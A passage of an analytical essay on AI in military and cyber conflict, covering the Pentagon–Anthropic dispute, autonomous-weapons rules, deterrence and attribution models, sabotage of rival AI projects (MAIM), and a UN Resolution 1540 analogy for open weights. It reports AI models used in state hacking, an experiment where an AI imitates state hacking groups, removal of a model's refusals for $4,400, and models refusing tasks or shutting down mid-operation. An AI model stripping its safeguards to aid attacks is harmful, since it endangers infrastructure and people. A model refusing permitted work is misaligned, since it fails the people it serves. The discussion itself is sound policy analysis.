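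China's army, the PLA, does use such models. Chinese procurement notices in 2025 included requests for military systems based on DeepSeek, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco presented a vehicle that used it. In 2024 researchers with ties to the PLA described ChatBIT, a military chatbot built from Meta's open-weight model Llama, although Meta's licence prohibited military use.

The 2025 hacking campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group is some evidence of how rivals use AI in practice. The group used Claude with almost no ethical limits, but people still made a few of the decisions in each attack. They may have done so because their superiors required it or because Claude made too many mistakes to work alone.

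### The American rules and the dispute with Anthropic

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last revised in 2023. It requires that these weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot, and a senior official can waive much of the review process in urgent cases. The United States has also promised to keep a person involved in decisions about nuclear weapons.

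In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". This led to a conflict with Anthropic, described in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, since March 2025. The terms let the department use it to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

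Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that the law had never anticipated. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February and threatened either to label it a supply chain risk or to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

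Anthropic refused. President Donald Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).

The courts have disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

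On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

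The Pentagon has been replacing Claude in the meantime. It planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It had also added ChatGPT and Grok to an AI portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

The government rejected a supplier's right to set ethical rules. Thayer (2026) defends this position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Trump's complaint was about political control, saying that how the military fights was a decision for "YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF".

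The judges who sided with the government also worried about whether the model would obey. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that the model was "still unpredictable". In the ruling, he wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

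This fear is only partly justified. By the time Lin ruled, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI of its kind. But a model can refuse a task because of its training, without anyone interfering, as the commercial version of Claude did at the CDC. Neither changing suppliers nor signing a contract that permits every lawful use removes that risk, so the military has to test each model on the work it will do.

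The bans on the two uses would have limited a network defender very little, because Claude Gov's terms allowed even offensive hacking. Rejecting the bans led the department to spend months replacing a model that Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities".

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new military command to develop AI and robotic weapons for all the armed services (Trevithick 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history", but the command still needs approval from Congress (Weeks 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’ In Warfare*). The target date is 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent 2026) reports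 that the planners received their first deadlines on 30 November.

The Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command is better evidence of haste than of weapons without human control, because a command can buy thousands of autonomous drones and still require a person to authorise each attack. The command will have its own budget and purchasing powers, and Bot Mutiny's *Hegseth's Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) relays The Intercept's criticism that these powers would weaken oversight. If the command buys weapons faster than testers can examine them, its commanders will know less about when those weapons fail. Chinese planners may also use the Pentagon's announcements to argue for fewer limits in China.

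### What Geneva decided

An international treaty could in theory hold both sides to the same limits. In October 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. On 21 November, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed to draft rules on these weapons, though supporters had hoped for much more. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a Peruvian diplomat's plan for 30 days of treaty negotiations over two years. Seven countries wanted to finish within one year.

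Most states at the conference wanted a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, and Russia objected through an all-night session. Ziegler (2026) calls the result minimal in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the parties will "elaborate by consensus" a text that may create no legal obligations, and that the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years.

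Russia, like any other party, can therefore also block the final text. Even a binding text would face the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors can't easily tell from examining a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval. The talks are also about weapons, so an AI that breaks into power companies or sorts intercepted messages would probably be outside the rules, although these are the uses an electricity company has most reason to fear.

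### How large the difference in handicap could be

If restrictions reduce the rival's effectiveness as well as the defender's, the ratio formula needs a second handicap, k, for the attacker:

p = kA / (kA + hD)

The table assumes equal resources and a defender at half effectiveness. The values of k are illustrations.

| Limits on the rival's AI | k | Rival's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 67% |
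| Five one-hour approvals in a ten-day attack | 0.98 | 66% |
| A fifth of its work is half as effective | 0.9 | 64% |
| The same handicap as the defender | 0.5 | 50% |
| Heavier political control than the defender's | 0.4 | 44% |

The second row is the most realistic for hacking. An attacker chooses when to start and can pause for an hour between steps, while a defender who waits an hour may find that the intruder has already taken over. The same approval rules would therefore hurt the defender more than the attacker. A rival does need obedience and political control, but that need gives the electricity company little protection from a planned intrusion.

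Both sides have to react quickly on a battlefield, so similar rules would hamper them about equally. The public evidence suggests that China and the United States both want obedient weapons, keep people in charge of nuclear decisions and feel pressure to automate the rest. The difference between their armed forces is probably small, and it could favour either side. The difference between any military and a civilian company may be bigger, because the company has to work within a commercial model's safeguards.

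These judgements depend on facts that outsiders mostly can't see. They can read China's position papers and procurement notices, but they don't know how many approvals a Chinese operation needs, how long each takes or whether a commander can waive them in wartime. Exercises might reveal some of this. If a swarm changes targets in half a second, nobody approved that change, although someone may have approved the whole target list beforehand. A defender also can't be sure that peacetime rules would last beyond the first day of a war, since changing them may take only one order and a software update.

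Chinese analysts have the same difficulty: they can read Directive 3000.09, but they can't check how often American officials waive it, and after the dispute with Anthropic they may doubt that it restrains anyone. If both sides plan for an unrestricted opponent, both have a reason to loosen their own limits, even if they would prefer to keep them.

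## Deterrence and attribution

A rival state whose AI has few limits may still hold back, because it has a lot to lose. If it blacks out a city, the victim can freeze its assets, cut off its trade, expose its spies or, in the worst case, bomb its territory. Its leaders also have to worry about staying in power. A defender may therefore be able to deter a state that it can't outmatch, whereas a gang of five people has no ports or power stations to lose.

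Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment means threatening a response that would leave the attacker worse off even if the attack succeeded. Restrictions on the defender's AI, such as requiring an electricity company's AI to get approval before disconnecting a substation, weaken denial because more attacks get through. They hardly affect punishment, because a state can still impose sanctions or launch missiles.

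In a simple model, an attacker goes ahead if

pG > qC

Here p is the chance that the attack succeeds, G is what the attacker gains if it does, q is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and C is what the punishment costs the attacker. Suppose a peer would gain $1 billion from an attack and lose $2 billion if punished. At equal strength, its expected gain is $500 million against an unrestricted defender and about $670 million against one at half effectiveness. If q is 60%, the expected loss from punishment is $1.2 billion, so the peer attacks neither. If q is 30%, the expected loss is $600 million, so the peer attacks the restricted defender but not the unrestricted one. The restriction can therefore determine whether a peer attacks when the victim has trouble proving who attacked it.

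### From detection to response

To punish an attack, the victim has to detect it, establish who was behind it, decide whether a response is worth the risk, signal what the response is for, and carry it out. If each of these five steps works nine times out of ten, the whole sequence works only 59% of the time. Espionage often goes unpunished because the victim never detects it. For example, a rival can decrypt copied messages without leaving a trace.

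Most of the work of deterrence and attribution can wait. An intruder may take over a network in minutes, but sanctions imposed two months later still hurt. A defender can keep AI out of retaliation altogether and let people deliberate for weeks, provided the attack hasn't destroyed its ability to respond.

Signals work best as warnings before an attack, and they can be vague. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without defining "sufficiently". No cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. That alone is weak evidence that such warnings work, since rivals may never have wanted to take it down. But Russian hackers did cut off electricity in Ukraine, which couldn't threaten a comparable response.

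### How investigators identify an attacker

Investigators start by comparing what the attackers left on the victim's machines, such as code and server addresses, with evidence from earlier attacks. Assured (2025), a cybersecurity publication, lists coding style, language, infrastructure and preferred targets among the clues. Hacking groups also have habits, which the American research organisation MITRE catalogues in a public database called ATT&CK. Intelligence agencies add what they learn from informants, intercepted messages and their own access to the attackers' networks. This is often the best evidence, but agencies rarely publish it for fear of losing the source, so outsiders have to take the conclusion on trust.

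*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides the attribution of AI-run attacks into three findings: which state's system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Proving one doesn't prove the others. The paper cites the Tallinn Manual, a guide by legal experts to international law on cyber operations. According to the manual, tracing an attack to a government's servers is usually not enough evidence to blame that government, because someone else may have broken into the servers.

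Public attribution can take days or months. The FBI named North Korea two days after the Binance theft of October 2026. On the day Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, malware called AcidRain disabled satellite modems across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU, 75 days later, on 10 May, according to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026). Attributing NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in June 2017, took more than seven months. Governments may know who was responsible much sooner, but they need time to agree with allies on what to say and what evidence to reveal.

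Investigators are rarely certain who carried out a cyberattack. Britain, for example, judged the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible for NotPetya. If a government responds whenever it is 90% sure, one in ten of those responses will target the wrong country. That error rate may be tolerable for expelling diplomats but not for an air strike, so a more severe response has to rest on stronger evidence.

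Attackers exploit this doubt by planting false clues. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that imitated North Korean tools. Researchers exposed the forgery within weeks, and the United States and Britain later blamed the GRU.

### Better disguises and faster investigations

AI could make such imitation easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 pose as five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea, using instructions based on each group's public ATT&CK profile. The model carried out 20 attacks on two simulated networks while another AI defended them. In the ten attacks on a company network, 55–80% of the techniques it used appeared in the profile of the group it was imitating. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for state hackers.

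The results support the more modest conclusion that the AI carried out generic attacks better than it imitated Russian or North Korean groups. The attacks covered only 4–34% of the relevant techniques in each profile, and they lacked the phishing emails, custom malware and efforts to destroy evidence that investigators associate with real groups. All 20 began with the same scanning and password guessing. Because the groups share many methods, an AI posing as one might match another's profile nearly as well. Several of the researchers work for a firm that sells security AI.

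Generic attacks are still a problem for deterrence. If a gang and a state use the same downloaded model with the same standard tools, their methods no longer distinguish them. The victim then doesn't know whom to punish, though it also isn't misled into punishing an innocent country. The target and motive can still offer clues, since a gang is unlikely to steal a ministry's treaty drafts and ask for no money. But AI can also hide the people involved. CSIS describes North Korean operatives who use deepfakes in video interviews to get remote jobs at Western technology firms.

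The experiment's results were more encouraging for denial. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded, while all ten on a military network failed or ended in stalemate, whichever of two very different models was defending. The military network consisted of separate segments, so an intruder in one couldn't easily reach the next. An electricity company can divide its network in the same way without a more powerful or less restricted AI.

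An attacker who uses a hosted model leaves traces in the developer's logs. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that neither the victim, who sees the attack, nor the developer, who sees the account, can easily connect the two. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the companies investigated separately before they discovered that it was the same incident.

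Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body, such as a police force, act for the victim by planting a distinctive marker, perhaps an unusual reference code, where the intruder's AI will read it. That body then asks AI developers to search a short period of their logs for the marker. If the attacker's software rewrites text before the model sees it, the marker can instead be a combination of topic, layout and style that the AI needs for its task. The method can't trace a model that a state runs in its own data centre. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* warns that defenders may lose much of their knowledge of AI attacks as attackers stop using hosted models.

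AI also speeds up investigations. *AURA* (2025) describes a team of AI agents for attribution, and *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) lists tasks that language models can attempt, including recognising reused servers and false flags. This work mostly involves reading, so a restricted AI can do it. But Balassone and colleagues cite research in which language models gave inconsistent and overconfident attributions, especially when they had little data. A government shouldn't retaliate on the basis of such attributions, and it usually has time for people to examine the evidence.

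### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Punishment stops working as a deterrent if the rival becomes too powerful to punish. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) addresses this danger. It also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but its best-known idea concerns states. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything, might be able to disarm all the others. The paper argues that the others would therefore sabotage its project before it got that far, and that no country would make an open bid for dominance knowing this. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

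MAIM assumes that superintelligence would bring overwhelming power, that rivals could see it coming, that they would rather risk war than submit, and that their sabotage would work. Hendrycks and Khoja defend the last assumption by arguing that frontier training needs data centres too big and hot to put underground easily, that most developers have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A state would begin with covert interference and escalate only if the project continued, first to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. Sabotage would stop a project even if nobody knew who was responsible.

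If deterrence worked, a cautious defender could spend two months testing each new model without fearing that a rival country would use the time to become unbeatable, but critics doubt nearly every part of the idea.

One difficulty is deciding where to put the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. Wildeford and Delaney observe in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at a huge fleet of AIs designing their successors without people. They cite projections that this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to react. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the AI safety institute MIRI, objects that the process could go much faster and that such a line comes dangerously late. A foreign spy may also fail to notice when the line is crossed if the change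 is gradual, with AI doing 80% of a developer's research one year, 90% the next, and eventually all of it.

Rivals may also hide their progress, a problem that AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) discusses. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Spying could solve this problem if it gave a state enough initial information, but a mistake could then start a conflict over a harmless project.

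Sabotage may only delay a project, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to one from before the damage. MIRI's essay notes that even Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. If sabotage delays a rival with a seven-month lead by two months, the rival is still five months ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state, because guarding against sabotage would also slow that state down.

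The most serious objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might not dare to sabotage an American project. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets without nuclear weapons, and that each would watch the other with near-paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja blame these dangers on the race itself and say that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. Such steps would help in an orderly crisis, but if both sides had announced that they might sabotage each other, either could mistake an accidental data centre fire for an attack.

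Better security makes this problem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became immune to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), projects would need security strong enough to keep small actors out but weak enough for states to monitor them and interfere. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, which stops most criminal syndicates but not a top-priority state operation. A developer that reached SL5 would protect its weights from theft, but it would also prevent its rival from using hacking or covert sabotage instead of missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid provocative hardening, but that may let a rival steal the model.

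Mazarr recommends that the United States and China instead promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse and protect its data centres and prepare society to function during disruption. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single moment would give one country total control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to deter conflict. Resilience suits a restricted defender because spare transformers and practised repair crews don't require an unrestricted AI. It would fail if Mazarr is wrong about gradual progress, and if progress were too fast to interrupt, MAIM would probably fail too.

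### Promising restraint

A threat deters a rival only if the rival expects to be safe when it complies. If China believed that the United States would use superior AI to conquer it anyway, it would have little reason to hold back. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival. A promise might not convince them, because powerful AI might make the United States so strong that it could break its word with almost no consequences, and because its leaders or their aims might change.

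A state can't prove that it is peaceful through expensive gestures, because an aggressive state would make the same gestures to avoid being attacked while it built its AI. Patell and Guest see more promise in having a state put something valuable at risk, which it would lose by breaking its word. For example, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, and the host could destroy them if the United States attacked. However, a country strong enough to attack its rivals might also be able to seize the chips. A more ambitious idea is to build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, but this would require technology that doesn't exist yet.

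The United States could take some measures sooner, such as training its AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, giving Congress more control over first strikes and appointing officials known for restraint. A rival would still struggle to check that nobody had retrained those models or hidden a more dangerous one.

Partial reassurance may be enough to prevent a war, because the rival is uncertain too. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that AI can make a country dominant, a 50% chance that the United States would get there first and a 40% chance that it would then threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 10%. If restraint measures cut the 40% to 20%, the combined risk falls to 5%. If China would start a preventive war only at a risk of 8% or more, it would then wait. Patell and Guest consider reassurance feasible under such uncertainty, but very difficult if American dominance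 looks inevitable.

Restrictions on AI can also reassure other countries. A model's refusal to help conquer another country is some evidence of the defender's peaceful intentions, if outsiders can verify it. But the defender also has an interest in hiding what its AI won't do. It could mostly resolve this tension by publishing its bans on aggression and keeping quiet about the gaps in its own defences.

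### Who can be deterred

Some small actors respond to threats as well. In May 2021 an attack by DarkSide, a ransomware gang, led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States. Facing sudden attention from the US government, the gang said it only wanted money and would choose its victims more carefully. It announced its closure within days, and in June American investigators seized about $2.3 million of the ransom Colonial had paid. Other gangs carried on, so the pressure probably affected whom gangs attacked more than it reduced extortion.

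The threat of prison doesn't deter an attacker who wants to die. Such an attacker usually still wants the attack to succeed, so the defender can deter them through denial, which means making success unlikely. The defender depends almost entirely on denial against these attackers, and restrictions on the defender's AI make denial less effective. A thousandfold lead over the attacker makes this loss of deterrence trivial for most crimes, but not for a weapon that could start a pandemic.

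States can hide their involvement in an attack by using a gang as a proxy. After the pipeline attack, President Joe Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had "some responsibility to deal with this" because the attackers were in Russia. International law makes it hard to hold a state responsible for what its proxies do. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had armed, trained and financed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but didn't hold the United States responsible for all their crimes.

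Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding the machines behind an attack, then an 80% chance of identifying the gang, then a 40% chance of proving that a state gave the order. The state's risk of exposure is then about 29%. In the model of the $1 billion attack, that is low enough for a peer to attack a restricted defender but not an unrestricted one. The victim can punish a state for sheltering a gang, which is easier to prove than ordering an attack. It can also match the punishment to its confidence, imposing sanctions on a probable patron and using force only against a proven one.

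Deterrence can therefore reverse the split thesis in practice. Gangs attack all the time, though a restricted AI can usually beat them. The AI is technically weakest against a peer, but a peer has the most reason to avoid an all-out attack. The peer will instead test the AI with spying, theft and quiet intrusions that don't justify heavy retaliation. Lawfare suggests that AI could intensify such low-level campaigns until they substitute for war, though there is little evidence so far that it makes them more effective, not just more efficient.

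This protection could also disappear suddenly. A state that has decided to go to war has already accepted sanctions and retaliation, so the threat of them no longer protects the power grid. The electricity company's AI would then face that state's full strength for the first time, with its approval rules still in place unless someone had planned for war.

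## UN Resolution 1540 as a model for keeping dangerous AI from non-state actors

Threats don't stop terrorists who expect to die, but those terrorists still need a weapon. Rival powers that won't limit their own weapons may still agree to keep the worst ones from such groups, as they did in 2004 when the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. If the United States and China made a similar deal about AI, it wouldn't limit the rival state's own AI, but small actors would have to use weaker models, and a defender with a restricted AI could keep a large lead over them.

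### What Resolution 1540 requires

The resolution was prompted partly by fear of terrorism after September 2001 and partly by the case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme and confessed in February 2004 to passing nuclear technology abroad. His network had used private companies in several countries to supply Libya, Iran and North Korea. Existing treaties bound only the states that had joined them and dealt mainly with governments' own actions.

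In *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the UN Security Council declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security. A briefing paper by the British research institute Chatham House explains that this finding let the Council set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. From 28 April 2004, every UN member therefore had the same duties under the resolution, whatever treaties it had signed.

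The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". This covers a smuggler, a sect or a company, but not a government laboratory. In *Security Council Resolution 1540*, Datan (2005) points out that the text doesn't define "terrorist". The resolution began as a broader initiative against proliferation and became a narrower code of conduct that the Council's five permanent members could accept. All five have nuclear weapons, and the resolution doesn't require them to give up any.

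Resolution 1540 requires every state to refuse any support to non-state actors who try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them. States must also pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport or use these weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does. Most of the practical work comes from the duty to control "related materials", the equipment and substances from which someone could make a weapon. States must count and guard these materials, watch their borders for smuggling and license exports.

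A Security Council committee reviews states' progress reports, the first of which were due within six months. The resolution invites richer states to help those that lack the lawyers, equipment or money to comply. It provides for no inspections or penalties. It requires "appropriate effective" measures but doesn't define either word, so each government largely judges its own work.

### The record and the critics

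By April 2006, 129 states had sent the committee a first report. The number rose to 168 by 2011, 176 by 2016 and more than 180 of the UN's 193 members by 2022. In 2011 the committee counted about 140 states with laws against proliferation, up from 65 five years earlier. States have been slower to count and guard the materials than to pass laws, and their controls on biological materials lag behind those on nuclear and chemical ones.

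The Council first gave the committee two years. Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* records an extension in 2006, and others followed. The latest, in November 2022, extends its mandate to November 2032. Any permanent member could have vetoed that extension, but none did, even though Russia had invaded Ukraine nine months earlier. This is good evidence that great powers can keep a shared interest in disarming terrorists even while bitterly opposed on almost everything else.

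It is hard to tell whether the resolution has prevented any attacks. A government can report a law that nobody enforces. No terrorist group has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, so the lack of such attacks since the Security Council adopted the resolution in 2004 does not show that it works. Islamic State made mustard gas and used it in parts of Iraq and Syria where neither government could enforce its laws.

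At an open debate six days before the vote on the resolution, several governments objected that the 15-member Security Council was making law for all other countries, which is normally done by treaty. Pakistan was among them, though it voted for the resolution. States without nuclear weapons also complained that the text included too little about disarmament.

Poorer countries have the more practical problem that a foreign ministry with only a few lawyers has to write export rules for equipment its customs officers have never seen. Many of the 17 states that still hadn't reported in 2016 were small or poor African countries. North Korea hadn't reported either, though presumably not because it lacked staff or expertise.

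### What the same duties would mean for AI

The table shows one way to apply the resolution's duties to AI. An AI agreement would have to secure model weights, the chips that run them and access to the models that companies host.

| Duty in Resolution 1540 | AI version | Who would keep account | How a violation might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse support | Give no militia or hired hacker a frontier model without safeguards | Intelligence and defence ministries | A proxy's attacks need abilities that no public model has |
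| Pass laws | Forbid anyone to publish or sell weights above a danger threshold | Prosecutors and national testing institutes | Tests find that a downloadable model is above the threshold |
| Count and guard materials | Protect weights from criminals and insiders, and log every copy | Developers, with outside inspectors | Unexplained data leaves the building |
| Control borders and exports | License chip sales and check who rents computing power | Chip makers, cloud companies and customs | Chips are missing, or report the wrong location |
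| Control end users | Verify customers who want help with hacking or virology | Developers | Customers resell their accounts |
| Report to the committee | Report safeguards and serious incidents | Governments | A victim reveals an incident that its government kept quiet |

The resolution's legal duty would need the most changes to cover AI. No ordinary business needs a nerve agent weapon, so the Security Council could forbid every non-state actor to possess one. But OpenAI and Moonshot are also non-state actors unless a government authorises their work. An AI agreement would have to either license such companies to possess dangerous weights or ban only the publication of those weights.

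The definition also leaves out middle-tier states such as North Korea. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 paper that proposed deterrence by sabotage, uses a wider category of "rogue actors", which includes small pariah states as well as terrorists. That category fits the danger better, but it would be harder to put into a UN resolution because some of those states have a patron with a veto on the Security Council.

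The paper's nonproliferation half describes many of the controls an agreement would need. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also time signals from several known places to estimate its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and switch itself off if it was in the wrong country. The paper accepts that smugglers would still get some chips through.

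Chip controls would do more to limit how many copies of a model a gang can run than to stop it from running one. A long hacking attempt with an open-weight model costs very little. A gang can also rent computing power without owning a chip, so cloud companies would have to check who their customers are. Even then, the controls would not cover a small model on a home computer.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends securing model weights against well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against a superpower. Security strong enough to stop a superpower could take years to build and drive out foreign researchers, including the many Chinese nationals at American AI companies. This recommendation fits the logic of Resolution 1540, because rival powers could keep spying on each other while both kept terrorists out. The paper considers the public release of weights that could help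 someone make weapons of mass destruction potentially far more dangerous than theft by a rival, because a release can't be undone.

It therefore proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. Exam results alone would be a poor measure of that capability. Some downloadable models probably already score as well as expert virologists, but the best models of mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help in a real laboratory. The two powers would need to agree on a test closer to actual weapons work, and neither will want to publish one.

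### Why weights are harder to control than uranium

An inspector can tell whether uranium is missing by weighing it. If a store should hold 100 kilograms and holds 95, five are missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. The inspector would have to notice the data leaving, and if even one copy gets out unnoticed, the thief can make many more from it.

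*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that some users remove a published model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it for ordinary work. Licences that prohibit misuse are also hard to enforce, as Meta found when researchers with ties to China's army used Llama.

AI's wide civilian use is a further difficulty. Few businesses handle enriched uranium, and those that do expect inspectors, whereas many businesses use AI models to answer customers, write software and summarise medical notes. A model that finds security flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so a ban on everything that could help a criminal would stop a large part of the economy.

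Pathogens are a closer comparison to AI than uranium is because, like AI models, they can be copied from a single sample and have legitimate uses in thousands of laboratories. Resolution 1540 covers pathogens, so copying and civilian use don't make an agreement impossible. But the resolution has a weaker record on biological materials, where states have been slow to put controls in place, which suggests they would be slow to control AI under a similar resolution too.

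The threshold would also keep moving. A list of dangerous AI abilities could be out of date within months, because developers find new ways to get more out of models they have already published. An export list for uranium stays useful for a long time because uranium's properties don't change.

### The House report on Chinese models

Some of the strongest open-weight models come from the great powers' own companies, a situation with no parallel in 2004, when the UN adopted Resolution 1540. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees released a joint report on the Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes an American developer's finding that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months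 earlier.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) also gives an estimate from the report that cutting the Zhipu model's refusals from about 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6% cost $4,400. RAND's lone professional, who has $10,000, could afford that twice. The chairmen also cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

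The report is also evidence that model weights would be hard to account for. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year. The American company Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an outside developer recognised it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use the models. The committees spent seven months on an investigation centred on three companies that answered their questions. A UN committee that reads governments' reports would have little chance of finding a gang's copy of a model.

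The chairmen have a conflict of interest in proposing remedies, because they treat open weights partly as a danger and partly as a market that the United States is losing. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) lists several of their 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and a national effort to build American open-weight models. American models would make companies less dependent on Beijing, but a criminal could download them as easily as Chinese ones. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees wanted to know whether American companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

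China has a similar conflict. The chairmen accuse Beijing of using cheap open models to make other countries dependent on it. The state-run newspaper Global Times, in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), quoted Chinese experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it reflected American fear of losing technological dominance. Both accusations are plausible, and they give each government an easy reason to dismiss the other's safety concerns as a sales tactic.

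### Why Beijing allows the releases

The Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers that officials didn't see the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Open models bring Chinese companies attention, investors and users abroad, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. They also suit companies that are short of chips, because customers can run them on their own hardware.

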